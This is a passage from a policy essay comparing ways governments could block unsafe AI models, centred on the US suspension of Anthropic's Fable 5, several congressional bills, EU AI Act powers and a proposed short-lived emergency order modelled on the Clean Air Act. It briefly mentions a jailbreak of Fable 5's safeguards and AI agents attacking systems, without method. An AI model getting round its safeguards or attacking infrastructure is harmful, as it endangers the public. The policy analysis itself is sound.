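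No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled. The company dropped its case after access returned, according to a Law360 headline quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Courts generally don't rule on disputes that have ended. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, dismissed an appeal over arms export licences because the State Department had dropped its policy of refusing them to the company involved. An agency can therefore stop a product for several weeks, get what it wants and withdraw the order before a judge examines it.

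Anthropic objected more to how the US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 than to the government's power to block models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

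### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have mostly favoured letting officials act first. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating the September Senate bill that would let companies go to court only after the government had blocked a model. They wanted to legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. They also wanted to override state AI laws, which might have included a Californian power to block models.

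Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. Its emergency power is the most carefully limited of the federal proposals. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the July version would work:

- An independent verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
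- The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.
- A final order would need a full written finding. It would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
- Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
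- The developer could ask for a fast hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to federal court in Washington.

This procedure would have forced Lutnick to give reasons in June, but it might not have brought the dispute before a judge any sooner, because the whole episode would have ended before a 45-day provisional order expired. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary who cited the danger of foreign spies instead, as Lutnick did, might be able to avoid it.

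Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to have an advanced model evaluated by an independent verification organisation, then get approval before releasing it.

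Schiff's licensing plan would formalise something the Trump administration already does informally. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can choose to give the government early access to their most capable models. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI agreed. A developer that has just seen officials shut down a competitor's models may not feel free to refuse such a request. It also lacks the deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

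Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities, a power that none of the other bills includes.

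Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could therefore stop models without the evaluators and safety standards that are supposed to inform its decisions, which is roughly the position it was in last June.

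These three bills, unlike Anthropic's federal draft, would not override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft is also the only main federal proposal that would make the government persuade a judge first.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act took effect. It can evaluate a model, demand that the developer reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

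The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval to act. A developer can challenge its decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. Before demanding anything, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with the developer, who may end the matter by promising to fix the problem. This dialogue is better suited to a flaw that takes months to repair than to an AI agent that is attacking a hospital.

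The Commission's powers also have two large gaps. It can keep a model out of Europe but can't stop people elsewhere from using it, and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption would have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, both extend to internal use. The Commission does not seem to have ordered a model off the market so far.

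### Expertise and speed

The usual argument for letting an agency decide is that it can hire people who test AI models for a living, but officials don't always ask their experts first. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong. Public accounts don't show whether Lutnick had their assessment of Amazon's technique when he signed the letter.

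A judge knows less about AI than an agency does but has to listen to both sides before issuing a lasting order. Anthropic's lawyers would have pointed out at once that cheaper models could do the same thing, and the government would have had to respond. The best arrangement may be for experts to test the models and a judge to check that they tested the right thing.

Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for licensing, because officials would have to examine every powerful model instead of only the suspicious ones. Khan warns that OpenAI's proposed requirement for federal tests before release would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. An overworked agency would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly.

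Speed favours agencies mainly during an attack by AI agents, when even a day's wait for a judge's emergency order could be disastrous.

But officials have less reason to hurry once a model has been shut off. Lutnick took less than four days after the models' release to restrict them and 18 days to withdraw the restrictions. Some of that time went into building and testing the new filter, but a customer in Canada who used Fable 5 for ordinary legal work had to wait in the meantime.

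### Political misuse, secrecy and accountability

In February the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some observers wondered whether the June order was part of the same dispute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. But officials treated the two companies differently, because they made a request to OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic an order after its launch.

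If the government had to go to court first, an attorney general could still single out a developer for political reasons, but he would have to show a judge evidence about a particular model. A weak case would probably fail before it did much damage, whereas an agency that acts first can do the damage before anyone tests its evidence.

The department made the suspicion worse by not publishing its letter or explaining the threat. Just Security notes that such secrecy is normal for is-informed letters, which the government often uses to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Keeping some details secret made sense, because publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals. But other developers could not learn what kind of flaw might get their own models banned. A court can usually seal the technical details and still publish its reasons.

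Accountability is the best argument for giving one official the power to block a model. Under Anthropic's proposal, if a dangerous model got through, the attorney general could blame the judge for refusing the order, and the judge could blame the evaluator for a weak report. A commerce secretary who could act alone would have no one else to blame. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick never had to defend the June order in court, and voters can't easily judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by sending every order to Congress.

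### An emergency order that expires

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by letting an official stop a model immediately, but for only a few days, and requiring the state to go to court to keep it off longer. The company would bear any losses from those first days, and the burden of proof would then return to the state.

US air pollution law already works roughly this way. Under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can sue to stop pollution that poses an imminent and substantial danger. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, the EPA can issue its own order, effective immediately, after consulting state and local officials and trying to confirm its information. The order expires after 60 days, but suing before then extends it by 14 days, or longer if the judge agrees.

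The EPA used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery had reopened in February and twice sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The agency ordered it to stop operating for up to 60 days, and the Justice Department sued on 12 July, just before the order would have expired.

A later case under the same law began in court. In February 2023 the Justice Department sued Denka, which ran a synthetic rubber plant in Louisiana, over emissions of a chemical that the EPA considers a likely cause of cancer. The case never reached trial, and the department dropped it in March 2025 under a new administration. A cancer risk that builds up over decades is less urgent than oil falling on houses, which explains part of the difference in speed. But the Denka case suggests that a power only courts can use can leave a disputed danger in place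 for years.

The refinery case also shows a weakness of the mixed design. Limetree Bay had run out of money by the time the government sued, and it agreed to keep following the order's terms, so no judge tested the evidence behind those terms. Sixty days is hard for a struggling refinery to wait out, and it would be harder for an AI startup with one product.

A California law could use a much shorter period. For example, it could let an official pause a model for seven days and require the attorney general to ask a judge within that time to extend the pause. In the water treatment plant hypothetical, if an official had paused the model on Tuesday, the state would have had to go to court by the following Tuesday.

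Such a rule would also have required Lutnick to defend his order before a judge by 19 June, and Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models. If the judge had found the evidence weak, Fable 5 could have returned 11 or 12 days earlier. If the judge had agreed with the order, the public would have had a better reason to believe Lutnick.

An official could let an order expire and issue an identical one the next day, so the law should require new evidence for a second order. The official should also have to give written reasons on the first day so the company can prepare for the hearing. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the judge should be able to extend the pause briefly while deciding.

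The power should also cover only the gravest and most immediate dangers, such as an attack already under way or a model that could help cause mass deaths within days. For a release planned weeks ahead, the attorney general would usually have time to go to a judge first, as Anthropic proposed.
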